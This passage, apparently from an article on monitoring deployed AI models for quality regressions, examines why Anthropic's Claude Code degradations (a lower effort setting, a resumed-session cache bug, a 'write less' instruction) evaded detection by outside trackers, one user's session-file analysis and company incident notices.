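- The lower effort should have shortened the model's output, as it did in LiveNerf's test. Anthropic had made that change on purpose, so an alarm would have told it nothing new.
- The bug affected only resumed sessions, so an overall quality average would have diluted it. It also made the servers reprocess text that they would normally have kept in a cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits early. A chart of failed cache lookups in resumed sessions could have shown the bug directly.
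- The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal tests. A broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, LiveNerf's panel would probably have missed it. By the figures of Kübler and colleagues, a single test would need roughly 700 paired questions to detect it four times in five.

Users again reported the problem. Anthropic's staff often ran different versions of the software, and an unrelated internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce. The API was unaffected throughout, so an outsider who sent fixed prompts through it would have seen no change.

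One user, Stella Laurenzo, compared Claude Code with its own past behaviour by analysing 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, and that it was reasoning less. The symptoms she reported broadly matched the faults that Anthropic later confirmed, though the company's report did not verify all her claims. Her analysis resembles a control chart with a personal baseline, but it is a single case, with no period without changes from which to estimate how often such an analysis would find a decline that wasn't there. None of these trackers, audits and company reports includes a chart of live traffic with a baseline for each user and a measured false-alarm rate.

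Companies' incident notices could help to fill that gap, since an operator could check past alarms against them. The notices often contain little detail at first. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced only that the company was investigating a potential issue with three parts of its API. Notices also cover only problems the company has noticed, so an alarm without a matching notice may still be correct.
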